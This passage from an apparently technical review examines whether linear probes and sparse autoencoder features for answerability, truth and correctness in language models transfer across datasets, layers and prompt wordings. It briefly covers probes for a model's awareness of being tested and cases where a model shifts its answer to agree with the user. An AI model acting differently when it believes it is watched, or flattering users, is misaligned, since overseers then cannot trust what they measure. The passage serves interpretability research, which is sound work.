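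They also tested sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\,d_k$$

Each vector $d_k$ has an activation $f_k(h)$, called a feature, and most features are zero for any given input. Training the autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, so that a feature for answerability would work on any dataset.

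The autoencoders for Gemma 2 had about 131,000 features. Heindrich and colleagues searched for single features that predicted the SQuAD labels, fitting only a scale and a constant for each. The best reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, roughly ten points below the linear probe. A few of them matched the probe on the simple questions and did well on the actor dataset, where the probe did badly, but they did poorly on BoolQ_3L. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature on the other datasets.

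When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with more than 80% accuracy on each one. Chance doesn't explain this, since the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 60% even on the smallest dataset. But at layer 20, the features that worked on BoolQ_3L, the equations and the actors were not the ones the SQuAD search had found. Heindrich and colleagues see this mainly as a failure of the search method. It could also mean that there is no general answerability feature, because a feature that responds to famous names would be enough to separate the actors.

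### A fixed direction and a fitted classifier

Lavi and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA. RepLiQA's documents were written by people and are not on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. From each dataset they took 1,200 training, 800 validation and 2,000 test questions, half of them unanswerable. They built a difference-of-means direction and a logistic regression classifier on each dataset and tested both on the other three, for twelve transfers per model.

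On its training dataset, the classifier detected slightly more of the unanswerable questions than the direction did (87.0% vs. 83.6% in Llama and 86.4% vs. 81.9% in Gemma). On other datasets, recall fell by an average of 30.2 points for the classifier and 7.4 points for the direction.

However, recall counts only the unanswerable questions, so a direction that flags nearly everything has high recall. On MuSiQue, Llama's SQuAD direction caught 98% of the unanswerable questions but also flagged 84% of the answerable ones. Conversely, the MuSiQue direction caught only 19% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions. These opposite errors partly cancel in the average recall. Because the test sets are balanced, accuracy can be calculated from the full results, and it fell by about 12 points in Llama and 8 in Gemma.

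The researchers also report F1 averaged over the two classes, which penalises both kinds of error. On SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, transferred directions beat transferred classifiers by 1.8 to 11.9 points. The classifiers did better only on MuSiQue, by 8.4 to 12.2 points.

### Shifted thresholds and lost signals

A transferred direction can fail for two quite different reasons. It may no longer separate the classes, in which case no threshold will help. Or it may still rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones, but with all the scores higher or lower than before. Suppose that every hidden state in the new dataset is shifted by the same vector $\delta$, perhaps because the passages are longer. Each score then changes by the same amount:

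$$s(h+\delta)=s(h)+\frac{\delta^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The ranking and the AUROC stay exactly as they were, but the old threshold may now put almost every question on the same side.

To tell these cases apart, Lavi and colleagues kept each direction fixed and chose a new threshold on the validation questions of the new dataset. The table shows the six Llama transfers that involve MuSiQue. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies can be calculated from the other columns.

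| Direction from → tested on | Unanswerable flagged, old threshold | Answerable flagged, old threshold | Accuracy, old threshold | Unanswerable flagged, new threshold | Answerable flagged, new threshold | Accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 → MuSiQue | 98 | 84 | 57 | 77 | 23 | 77 |
| RepLiQA → MuSiQue | 97 | 79 | 59 | 76 | 26 | 75 |
| Natural Questions → MuSiQue | 96 | 72 | 62 | 96 | 71 | 63 |
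| MuSiQue → SQuAD 2.0 | 19 | 0 | 59 | 78 | 13 | 83 |
| MuSiQue → RepLiQA | 37 | 0 | 68 | 91 | 9 | 91 |
| MuSiQue → Natural Questions | 28 | 3 | 62 | 75 | 21 | 77 |

In five of the six transfers, the threshold was clearly the main problem. With a new threshold, the SQuAD direction is as accurate on MuSiQue as MuSiQue's own direction, at 77%, and the MuSiQue direction is as accurate on SQuAD 2.0 as SQuAD's own direction, at 83%.

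The transfer from Natural Questions to MuSiQue barely changed, but this doesn't necessarily mean the signal was lost, because the table may contain results from a threshold that the researchers didn't properly recalibrate. Their rule picks the threshold that comes closest to catching every unanswerable question and flagging no answerable one. The reported threshold catches 96% of unanswerable questions but also flags 71% of answerable ones, which is no closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. If the direction worked at all, the rule should have picked a different threshold, and the researchers' plots show that the direction clearly separates the two kinds of question. The Natural Questions direction's thresholds for SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA also hardly moved, which fits the same explanation.

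After recalibration, accuracy over all twelve transfers was only about 3 points below that of directions built on the test dataset, in both models. The recalibrated direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers in Llama and 10 of 12 in Gemma, up from 7 of 12 in each under a permutation test. But the classifier kept its old threshold in this comparison, and it might also have improved with a new one.

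Recalibration helped even more on two datasets that don't test whether a passage contains an answer. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no settled answer, F1 rose from 46–57 to 71–79. On CREPE, whose forum questions may rest on a false assumption, it rose from 36–46 to 59–62. If these figures are averaged over the two classes, like the main results, random guessing would score a little under 50. So the directions separate the SelfAware questions fairly well and the CREPE questions only weakly.

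The transfer to SelfAware is surprising if the direction detects only what is missing from a passage, because no passage would settle SelfAware's questions. Lavi and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the direction represents unanswerability more broadly. But Wagner found that the question's words alone predict most of what a probe predicts on SelfAware, so the direction may be responding to an open-ended style of question. A general tendency to abstain would also explain the transfer.

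### Why a difference of means may transfer better

The fitted classifier did better than the direction on the dataset the classifier was trained on, and worse on most others. Memorising training questions can't explain this, because it would also have hurt the classifier on new questions from the same dataset. The classifier more likely learned a pattern that holds throughout that dataset but not in others.

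The mathematics of the two methods suggests how. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean hidden state of the unanswerable questions and $\mu_0$ that of the answerable ones. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The two weight vectors are then

$$v=\mu_1-\mu_0, \qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The second is the best linear rule if both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance. Under those conditions, logistic regression approaches it with plenty of data and a weak penalty. If the coordinates vary independently, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each difference by that coordinate's variance. The classifier therefore gives extra weight to coordinates that vary little within each class, even if the classes differ only slightly on them.

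In an invented example, one feature reflects missing information and another reflects a dataset cue. The class means differ by 2 on the first feature, which has a variance of 4, and by 1 on the second, which has a variance of 0.25. The difference of means gives the features weights of 2 and 1. The fitted classifier divides each difference by the variance, giving weights of $2/4=0.5$ and $1/0.25=4$, so it relies mainly on the cue.

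With a threshold halfway between the class means, the accuracy of any weight vector $u$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u^{\top}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{2\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new dataset, the cue still varies but has the same mean in both classes. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation for a messier cue, with a difference of 4 and a variance of 16.

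| | Weight on missing information | Weight on cue | Accuracy on training dataset | Accuracy on new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy cue, difference of means | 2 | 1 | 73% | 69% |
| Tidy cue, fitted classifier | 0.5 | 4 | 87% | 59% |
| Messy cue, difference of means | 2 | 4 | 73% | 55% |
| Messy cue, fitted classifier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 76% | 64% |

With the tidy cue, the classifier does better than the difference of means on the training dataset and worse on the new one, much as in the experiment by Lavi and colleagues. With the messy cue, the difference of means transfers worse, because it gives a large weight to any large difference between the classes, even a noisy one. A strong effect of prompt length could cause this. So whether the difference of means transfers better depends on the kind of cue in the training data.

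The two methods in the published comparison may also use different layers. The direction comes from the middle of the model, while the baseline is modelled on a 2023 classifier that used the last layer. If the baseline also used the last layer, some of the gap may come from the choice of layer rather than the method.

### Fine-tuned weights in "You Only Pass Once"

Luo and colleagues compared a fixed direction with methods that have many more trainable parameters. They used SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and a curated and a full version of MuSiQue. For every question, they prompted the model to reply "1" if the passage contained enough information and "2" if it did not.

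They tested four ways of getting a verdict from Qwen2.5-7B. The first was to take the model's own reply, and the second was to use the difference-of-means direction. The third was to retrain their editing network, which changes hidden states as the model runs, to make the model reply correctly. The fourth was to fine-tune the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

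| | Same dataset | Other datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | 82.5 | 80.2 | −2.3 |
| Editing network | 84.2 | 67.8 | −16.4 |
| LoRA weights | 91.2 | 68.9 | −22.3 |

The model's own replies, which required no training, were right 71.3% of the time, so both trained methods did slightly worse on a new dataset than asking the model. The researchers found the same reversal in Mistral-7B and in smaller versions of Qwen2.5. They conclude that a system should read the decision to abstain from the hidden state rather than train it into the model.

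LoRA weights trained on the curated version of MuSiQue were right 94.2% of the time on that version but only 56.9% on the full one, even though both come from the same source. The weights may have learned a cue that exists only in the curated version. The direction from the curated version scored 79.3% on that version and 70.4% on the full one, about the same as the 70.0% that the full version's own direction scored on the full version.

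But the methods weren't compared on equal terms. On each new dataset, the direction got a new threshold, set at the median of its scores there. LoRA and the editing network got no such adjustment, and with them the model gave whichever reply was more probable. Some of their losses could therefore come from a shifted threshold.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the decision rule matters a great deal. Luo and colleagues trained the editing network on MuSiQue to choose between two answers and "cannot answer", then tested it on HellaSwag, where it scored 68.2%. When they set a threshold on its probability of "cannot answer", using no labels, it scored 74.4%. On αNLI, the same change raised its score from 73.3% to 81.0%. They attribute most of the transfer gap to the decision rule. Training on αNLI and MuSiQue together also raised the HellaSwag score to 74.4% without the threshold,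 so more varied training data can partly replace recalibration.

A new threshold also helps the original, untrained model, raising its HellaSwag score from 70.2%, when it chose among the three options, to 78.4%. This weakens the direction's apparent advantage over asking the model, because the replies in the four-dataset comparison had no such adjustment. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the two MuSiQue versions, where the transferred directions beat the replies by about 16 to 17 points. On SQuAD 2.0, the replies scored 85.6%, slightly more than any transferred direction.

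Fitted classifiers can also transfer well. Luo and colleagues trained a small network on labelled αNLI states from the 7B model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.964 on HellaSwag.

### How realistic the new thresholds are

Lavi and colleagues used labelled questions from the new dataset to recalibrate the threshold. This is a reasonable way to test whether the signal is still present in the new dataset, but it doesn't test transfer to a dataset the researcher knows nothing about. Someone with 800 labelled questions could also use them to build a new direction, although setting a threshold probably requires far fewer labels because it is a single number.

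The median threshold needs no labels, but it assumes that half the questions are unanswerable, which is how Luo and colleagues built their test sets. If only 20% of questions were unanswerable, even a direction that ranked every question correctly would flag all of those plus answerable questions making up another 30% of the total. Its accuracy would be 70%, compared with 80% for a system that never flagged anything. In practice, users rarely know what share of questions is unanswerable, and that share may change.

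These problems affect the decision but not the ranking, so AUROC better measures whether a signal transfers. Luo and colleagues report AUROC for directions built on five datasets. The table shows how well each direction ranked the SQuAD 2.0 questions.

| Direction from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| MuSiQue | 0.865 | 0.916 |
| RepLiQA | 0.552 | 0.913 |
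| HellaSwag | 0.648 | 0.930 |
| αNLI | 0.648 | 0.805 |

In the smaller model, some directions transfer poorly. The RepLiQA direction separates RepLiQA's own questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but it is barely better than chance on SQuAD 2.0. The αNLI and HellaSwag directions score below 0.5 on RepLiQA. In the 7B model, the lowest AUROC among the twenty transfers is 0.766 and the average is about 0.88. Larger models may represent answerability more consistently across datasets, but two sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

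The choice of layer can also make a probe transfer badly. In the 3B model, the best layer for the full version of MuSiQue was the 34th of 36. When Luo and colleagues used the direction from that layer to decide when to abstain on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, the system did worse than the model alone. In the 7B model, where the selected layer was nearer the middle, the same procedure raised the share of correct answers and abstentions on RepLiQA from 62.2% to 74.6%.

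### Artifacts that datasets share

Successful transfer rules out cues found only in the training dataset, but not cues that both datasets share, which are likely if researchers built the datasets in similar ways. In the versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that Lavi and colleagues used, the unanswerable questions were created in the same way, by replacing paragraphs. If replaced paragraphs tend to share fewer words with the question, a direction that detects word overlap could work on both datasets. Word overlap may also help on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, so success on all four datasets does not provide independent confirmations.

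Transfer between datasets with different artifacts is better evidence that a probe detects missing information. Luo and colleagues built a 7B direction from HellaSwag, where a change of subject is enough to identify their unanswerable items. A direction that only detected topic changes should do poorly on SQuAD 2.0, because its unanswerable questions fit the passage. Yet the HellaSwag direction ranked the SQuAD questions almost as well as SQuAD's own direction did (0.930 compared with 0.932).

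This makes it unlikely that the probe detects only the topic. The model may have similar representations of irrelevant passages and relevant passages that lack the answer, because neither supports an answer. The direction could still reflect how closely the question's words match the passage, which varies within topics as well as between them. It could also reflect the model's readiness to reply that the information is insufficient, since the SQuAD prompt is about whether there is enough.

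Testing a text-only baseline under the same transfer would help to separate these possibilities. A researcher could train a classifier on word overlap, passage length and question length in one dataset, recalibrate it on another, and compare its AUROC with the direction's. If the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.55 on a dataset where the direction's stayed at 0.90, the direction could not be relying mainly on those features. The main comparisons by Lavi and colleagues and Luo and colleagues don't include such a baseline.

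### Prompt wording

A probe may also depend on the instructions around the question. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this for a different concept, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. The usual method takes the mean hidden state for prompts that present a task as an evaluation and subtracts the mean for prompts that present it as ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, used the same tasks in every wording, and combined the wordings into 36 pairs.

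Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions from different pairs of wordings, the similarity was only 0.375. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94.

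Wording alone also distinguished the two classes in the test data, where a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of training prompts, which removes any information about evaluation. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of scores published in an earlier study.

These figures don't apply directly to answerability, because Noël's method gives the two classes different instructions, so the effect of the wording remains in the direction. An answerability dataset normally uses the same instruction for both classes, and most of its effect disappears when the means are subtracted. But an answerability direction can also be almost perfectly stable when the questions change and still depend on how the researcher built the contrast. The very similar probes that Heindrich and colleagues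 got from different samples of SQuAD questions are therefore no evidence that another dataset would produce the same direction. In Qwen2.5, the directions from αNLI and HellaSwag had a cosine similarity of 0.58 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.75 at 7 billion, although the researchers had created the unanswerable items in the same way for both datasets.

The direct evidence on changing answerability prompts is more reassuring, though limited. Heindrich and colleagues reworded their SQuAD prompt in five ways, for example by calling the passage an "excerpt" and the question an "inquiry". Neither the linear probe nor the autoencoder features were sensitive to the rewording. Luo and colleagues changed the task by building a direction with a prompt that asks whether the passage is sufficient, then applying it to a prompt that asks for an answer but allows the reply "unanswerable". In the 7B model,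 the AUROC was 0.94 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.99 on RepLiQA, and 0.93 and 0.79 on the two versions of MuSiQue.

Both of those prompts, and the one Lavi and colleagues used throughout, mention that the answer may be missing. A model may check a passage more carefully when told this. A harder test would take a direction built with such a prompt and apply it, with the same threshold, to an ordinary prompt that only asks for an answer, because models most often invent answers under ordinary prompts.

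## How truth and uncertainty directions behave on new kinds of data

Related probes predict whether a statement is true, whether a model's answer is right, or how uncertain the model is. Researchers have tested these probes on more varied data than answerability probes, including negated statements, arithmetic and translated text. The results are relevant to answerability because the method is nearly the same. Each probe is usually a linear classifier on hidden states, and researchers often take its success as evidence that those states contain information the model's replies don't show. If a truth probe can score almost perfectly by responding to something other than truth, an answerability probe could also score that well without detecting missing information.

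### What each direction labels

| Direction | What the label describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement in the prompt | "The city of Paris is in France" is true |
| Correctness | The model's own answer | Asked when Charles Darwin was born, the model answers 1809, which is right |
| Uncertainty | The spread of the model's answers, or its confidence | Ten answers to the same question give four different years |
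| Answerability | The question and the information supplied | The passage about Darwin doesn't give his year of birth |

Labels for answerability, correctness and uncertainty can disagree. If a passage doesn't give Darwin's year of birth, a question asking for it is unanswerable from the passage, but a model may have learned the year in training and answer 1809 every time. Its answer is then correct and its uncertainty is low. A model could also make up the same shipping charge every time it attempts a maths problem that doesn't state one. Its uncertainty would again be low, but its answer would be wrong. So even a perfect correctness or uncertainty direction would misclassify some questions if used to detect missing information.

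Semantic entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. A researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten answers split evenly between two years give 1. Kossen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the repeated sampling. According to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, this made performance on new tasks depend less on the choice of layer. That is a useful property, but it doesn't show that such probes work well on new tasks.

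### Why negation can reverse a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and tested the classifiers on negated statements. Azizian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained this kind of failure with two directions. One separates true from false in all statements. The other separates them correctly in affirmative statements and the wrong way round in negated ones. A simple version writes the hidden state as

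$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the truth direction that reverses when a statement is negated.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $\mu=(0,0)$, $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$. The difference of means is $(2,4)$ for the two affirmative statements, which gives the direction $(1,2)$, and $(2,0)$ for all four statements, which gives the direction $(1,0)$. The last two columns give each statement's score along these directions, and a positive score means "true".

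| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the general direction has length $a$ and the other direction is at right angles to it with length $b$, this probe gives a true negated statement a score of $a^2-b^2$. It therefore transfers to negation only if the general direction is longer than the other.

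The second coordinate in the example is positive when the statement mentions France and negative when it mentions Australia, whether or not the statement contains the word "not". It reflects whether the city is in the country mentioned. A model could produce this coordinate from the association between the two names, before working out what the sentence claims.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probes separated true and false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32. But on negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, the truth direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10%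 for the general truth direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. The general direction became the stronger of the two in the middle layers, and the probes then worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a temporary stage in the model's processing.

Hidden states can contain information about truth even when a probe's AUROC is near 0, because reversing the probe's scores would separate true from false statements almost perfectly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new non-linear probes on negated statements instead of reusing old ones. These probes separated true from false statements just as well as probes on the original statements did. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore seems to come from what the classifier learned from its training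 data.

### From simple facts to harder statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is an early and influential study of truth directions. According to Poulis and colleagues, its main result is that these directions transfer across topics and sentence structures. Adding negated statements to the training data helped, but Azizian and colleagues describe the results on new datasets as still falling short. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes for the correctness of models' answers transferred between tasks needing similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between very different tasks. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

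Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models have no consistent truth direction and that more capable models have clearer ones. Their probes, trained on simple statements, transferred to logically altered statements and to question answering. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer to question answering as weaker and suspect that task difficulty is one reason.

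One experiment varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. An easy statement places a city in a country, while a harder one reads "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the hidden states did contain information about whether the harder statements were true, but the probe trained on easier ones missed most of it.

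Even a probe trained and tested on three-step arithmetic could perform poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 under one prompt. The model may not have computed the result by the end of the equation, which would leave little for any probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

The paper's clearest evidence for a shared signal comes from probes trained on the easiest arithmetic, equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". These probes had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated ones and pairs of facts. Equations and sentences about cities share very little wording, so wording cues are unlikely to explain the result.

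### A direction trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a correctness direction in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each TriviaQA question, let the model answer, and used the recorded states to build a difference-of-means direction that points towards correct answers. This direction can't depend on the wording of the answer, because the states come from before the model wrote it.

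They tested the direction on five other datasets and compared it with two baselines. One was a text classifier trained on the same TriviaQA questions, using vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represent a text's meaning. The other was the tested model's stated confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
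|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better on TriviaQA, but the direction transferred much better to questions about people, cities and simple arithmetic. This is good evidence that the direction reflects more than the style or topics of trivia questions. It could still reflect how familiar the model is with a name. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the highest-scoring were about Darwin and Einstein, and the lowest-scoring were about a British actor and an American filmmaker.

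The direction failed on GSM8K but did well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to come from problems with several steps. At the end of a GSM8K question, the model hasn't written any working, and whether it will succeed may not yet be settled. The paper instead describes the result as a failure on mathematical reasoning, and suggests that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions.

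Hidden states from GSM8K questions contain some signal, since classifiers built from them were right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. Part of the gap comes from the choice of layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K at layer 76, the best layer for TriviaQA, but 0.63 at layer 32. Switching from layer 76 to layer 32 also raised the AUROC on simple arithmetic from 0.84 to 0.98. The layer 32 figures are somewhat too favourable because the layer was chosen on the test dataset, but using a single layer chosen on trivia clearly understates how well the direction transfers.

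Thresholds transferred poorly, as they did with answerability directions. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with the threshold from TriviaQA.

This direction is also related to abstention. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted those replies as incorrect. These questions scored lower along the direction than questions the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers therefore suggest that the direction may measure confidence.

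### Paraphrases, typos and translation

The worst failure under paraphrase occurred in unusual models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but this fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions.

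Replacing a few words did about as much damage as translating the questions into another language and back. This suggests the direction depended on the exact wording. But fine-tuning on wrong answers may have created that dependence, so the result is weak evidence about truth directions in ordinary models.

Haller and colleagues tested ten ordinary models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed the word order (as in "Much to learn, you still have"), or translated the text into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. A drop in the score therefore means that true and false statements were harder for the probe to separate in the model's hidden states for that version. It can't come from a probe having learned the wrong cue on the original text.

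For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, the AUROC started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became more surprising to the model. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its low surprise would predict. The decline was as steep for exam questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so a right answer on the original question didn't guarantee a stable representation. The decline varied a lot between models and was much steeper for Llama 3.1 70B than for Gemma-3 4B.

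New training data can fix a probe that gets negated statements backwards, but it can't restore information that the model didn't extract from garbled text. A probe can fail a transfer test for either reason, so the researcher also has to train a probe on the new data and check whether it works.

### One general signal or several

Azizian and colleagues argue that no general correctness signal exists for a linear probe to find. They trained probes on models' answers to seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets, but most others did badly outside their own. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more complex classifier. The best weighted sum of six datasets' directions also did worse than the seventh dataset's own direction.

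On a new dataset, a probe with an ordinary threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. A more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

Their geometric evidence is less convincing. They describe directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. They also note that the hidden states form a separate cluster for each task, but a uniform shift between clusters would affect the threshold and not the AUROC.

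Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report much smaller similarities. In two small models, the directions from science questions, school biology and common misconceptions had similarities to one another between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction didn't transfer to misconceptions, which the researchers explain by the angle between the two directions. But the angle alone can't explain the results, because the science direction did transfer to related school subjects, even though it was almost as far from the biology direction as from the misconceptions direction.

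Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weight on a direction with almost no variation has almost no effect on its verdicts. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

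Suppose two probes have weights $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$, and the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, so the probes look like opposites. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives $99/101$, or 0.98, because both probes depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. The weighted similarity is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test data. Each dataset's own probe was nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores agreed closely with it had to do well too, which makes the 98% less surprising.

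Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one dataset often finds a mixture of them. Their probes transferred well among statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed when a model changed its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55), and when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which the researchers take as proof that a general direction exists.

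That last step needs care, because the joint probe had training examples from every dataset on which they tested it. Suppose that each of $K$ datasets has its own direction $u_k$ of length 1, and that all of these are at right angles. Their sum is $w=\sum_k u_k$, and for every dataset in the sum

$$u_j^\top w=1$$

If a new dataset's direction is at right angles to all of these, its dot product with their sum is 0. The sum can therefore work on every dataset used to build it and still be useless on a new one. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, which is consistent with this account. Ying and colleagues mention the possibility themselves.

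Good results on a dataset left out of training are stronger evidence of a shared signal. Ying and colleagues report that in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Junteng Liu and colleagues, 2024), probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues may have failed to find a general direction because they used only six datasets. The transfers from arithmetic to cities and from trivia to arithmetic also favour a shared signal, and each needed only one training dataset.

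Neither view explains all the results. Cohen and colleagues (2025) report that models have several types of uncertainty, and Kazei's correctness probes on ConfabQA and two other datasets transferred in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma. Many models plausibly have a signal that is shared by simple factual judgements but weakens when a task takes several steps or when the instructions change what counts as a right answer. Some of the disagreement may also come from the labels, since the better transfer results mostly concern the truth of short statements or answers to short questions, while Azizian and colleagues include long worked solutions.

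### What may carry over to answerability

Most successful transfers of answerability probes have been between datasets that pair a question with a passage. Correctness probes also transfer between similar datasets, even in the experiments that found no general signal. Transfer between passage datasets is therefore to be expected even if a missing passage detail, a missing quantity in a maths problem and a missing date in a booking each had its own direction. A better test would train a probe on several kinds of missing information and test it on a kind left out of training. If the probe failed, a new probe trained on the omitted kind would show whether the hidden states lacked the information or encoded it in a different direction.

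Negating a statement that a city is in a country reverses the label but keeps both names, so it exposes a probe that responds only to their association. The closest equivalent test for answerability is the booking request that says the dinner has moved from 14 March, which gives the old date but not the new one. The researcher should run this test at several layers, because the truth probes that got negation backwards were almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on.

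A direction's behavior also depends on the contrast used to build it. Armstrong and colleagues built one direction by contrasting right and wrong answers, and another by contrasting questions that included the right answer with the same questions without any answer. The second direction was more consistent from question to question, but it mostly detected the presence of an answer. In three small models, it chose the right answer only 26% to 35% of the time, compared with 45% to 67% for the first. Similarly, an answerability direction built by contrasting a good passage with an irrelevant one might mainly detect that a relevant passage is present.

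Prompt wording can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. In some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse when it was added. An answerability direction found with a prompt that mentions a possible missing answer may likewise fail under a prompt that doesn't.

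## Adding and removing the signal to test whether the model uses it

A probe only reads hidden states, so even if it works on many datasets, its success doesn't show that the signal it finds affects the model's replies. To test this, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs by erasing the signal, strengthening it, or swapping it between two prompts, and then see how the replies change.

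### Why a model may not use what a probe can find

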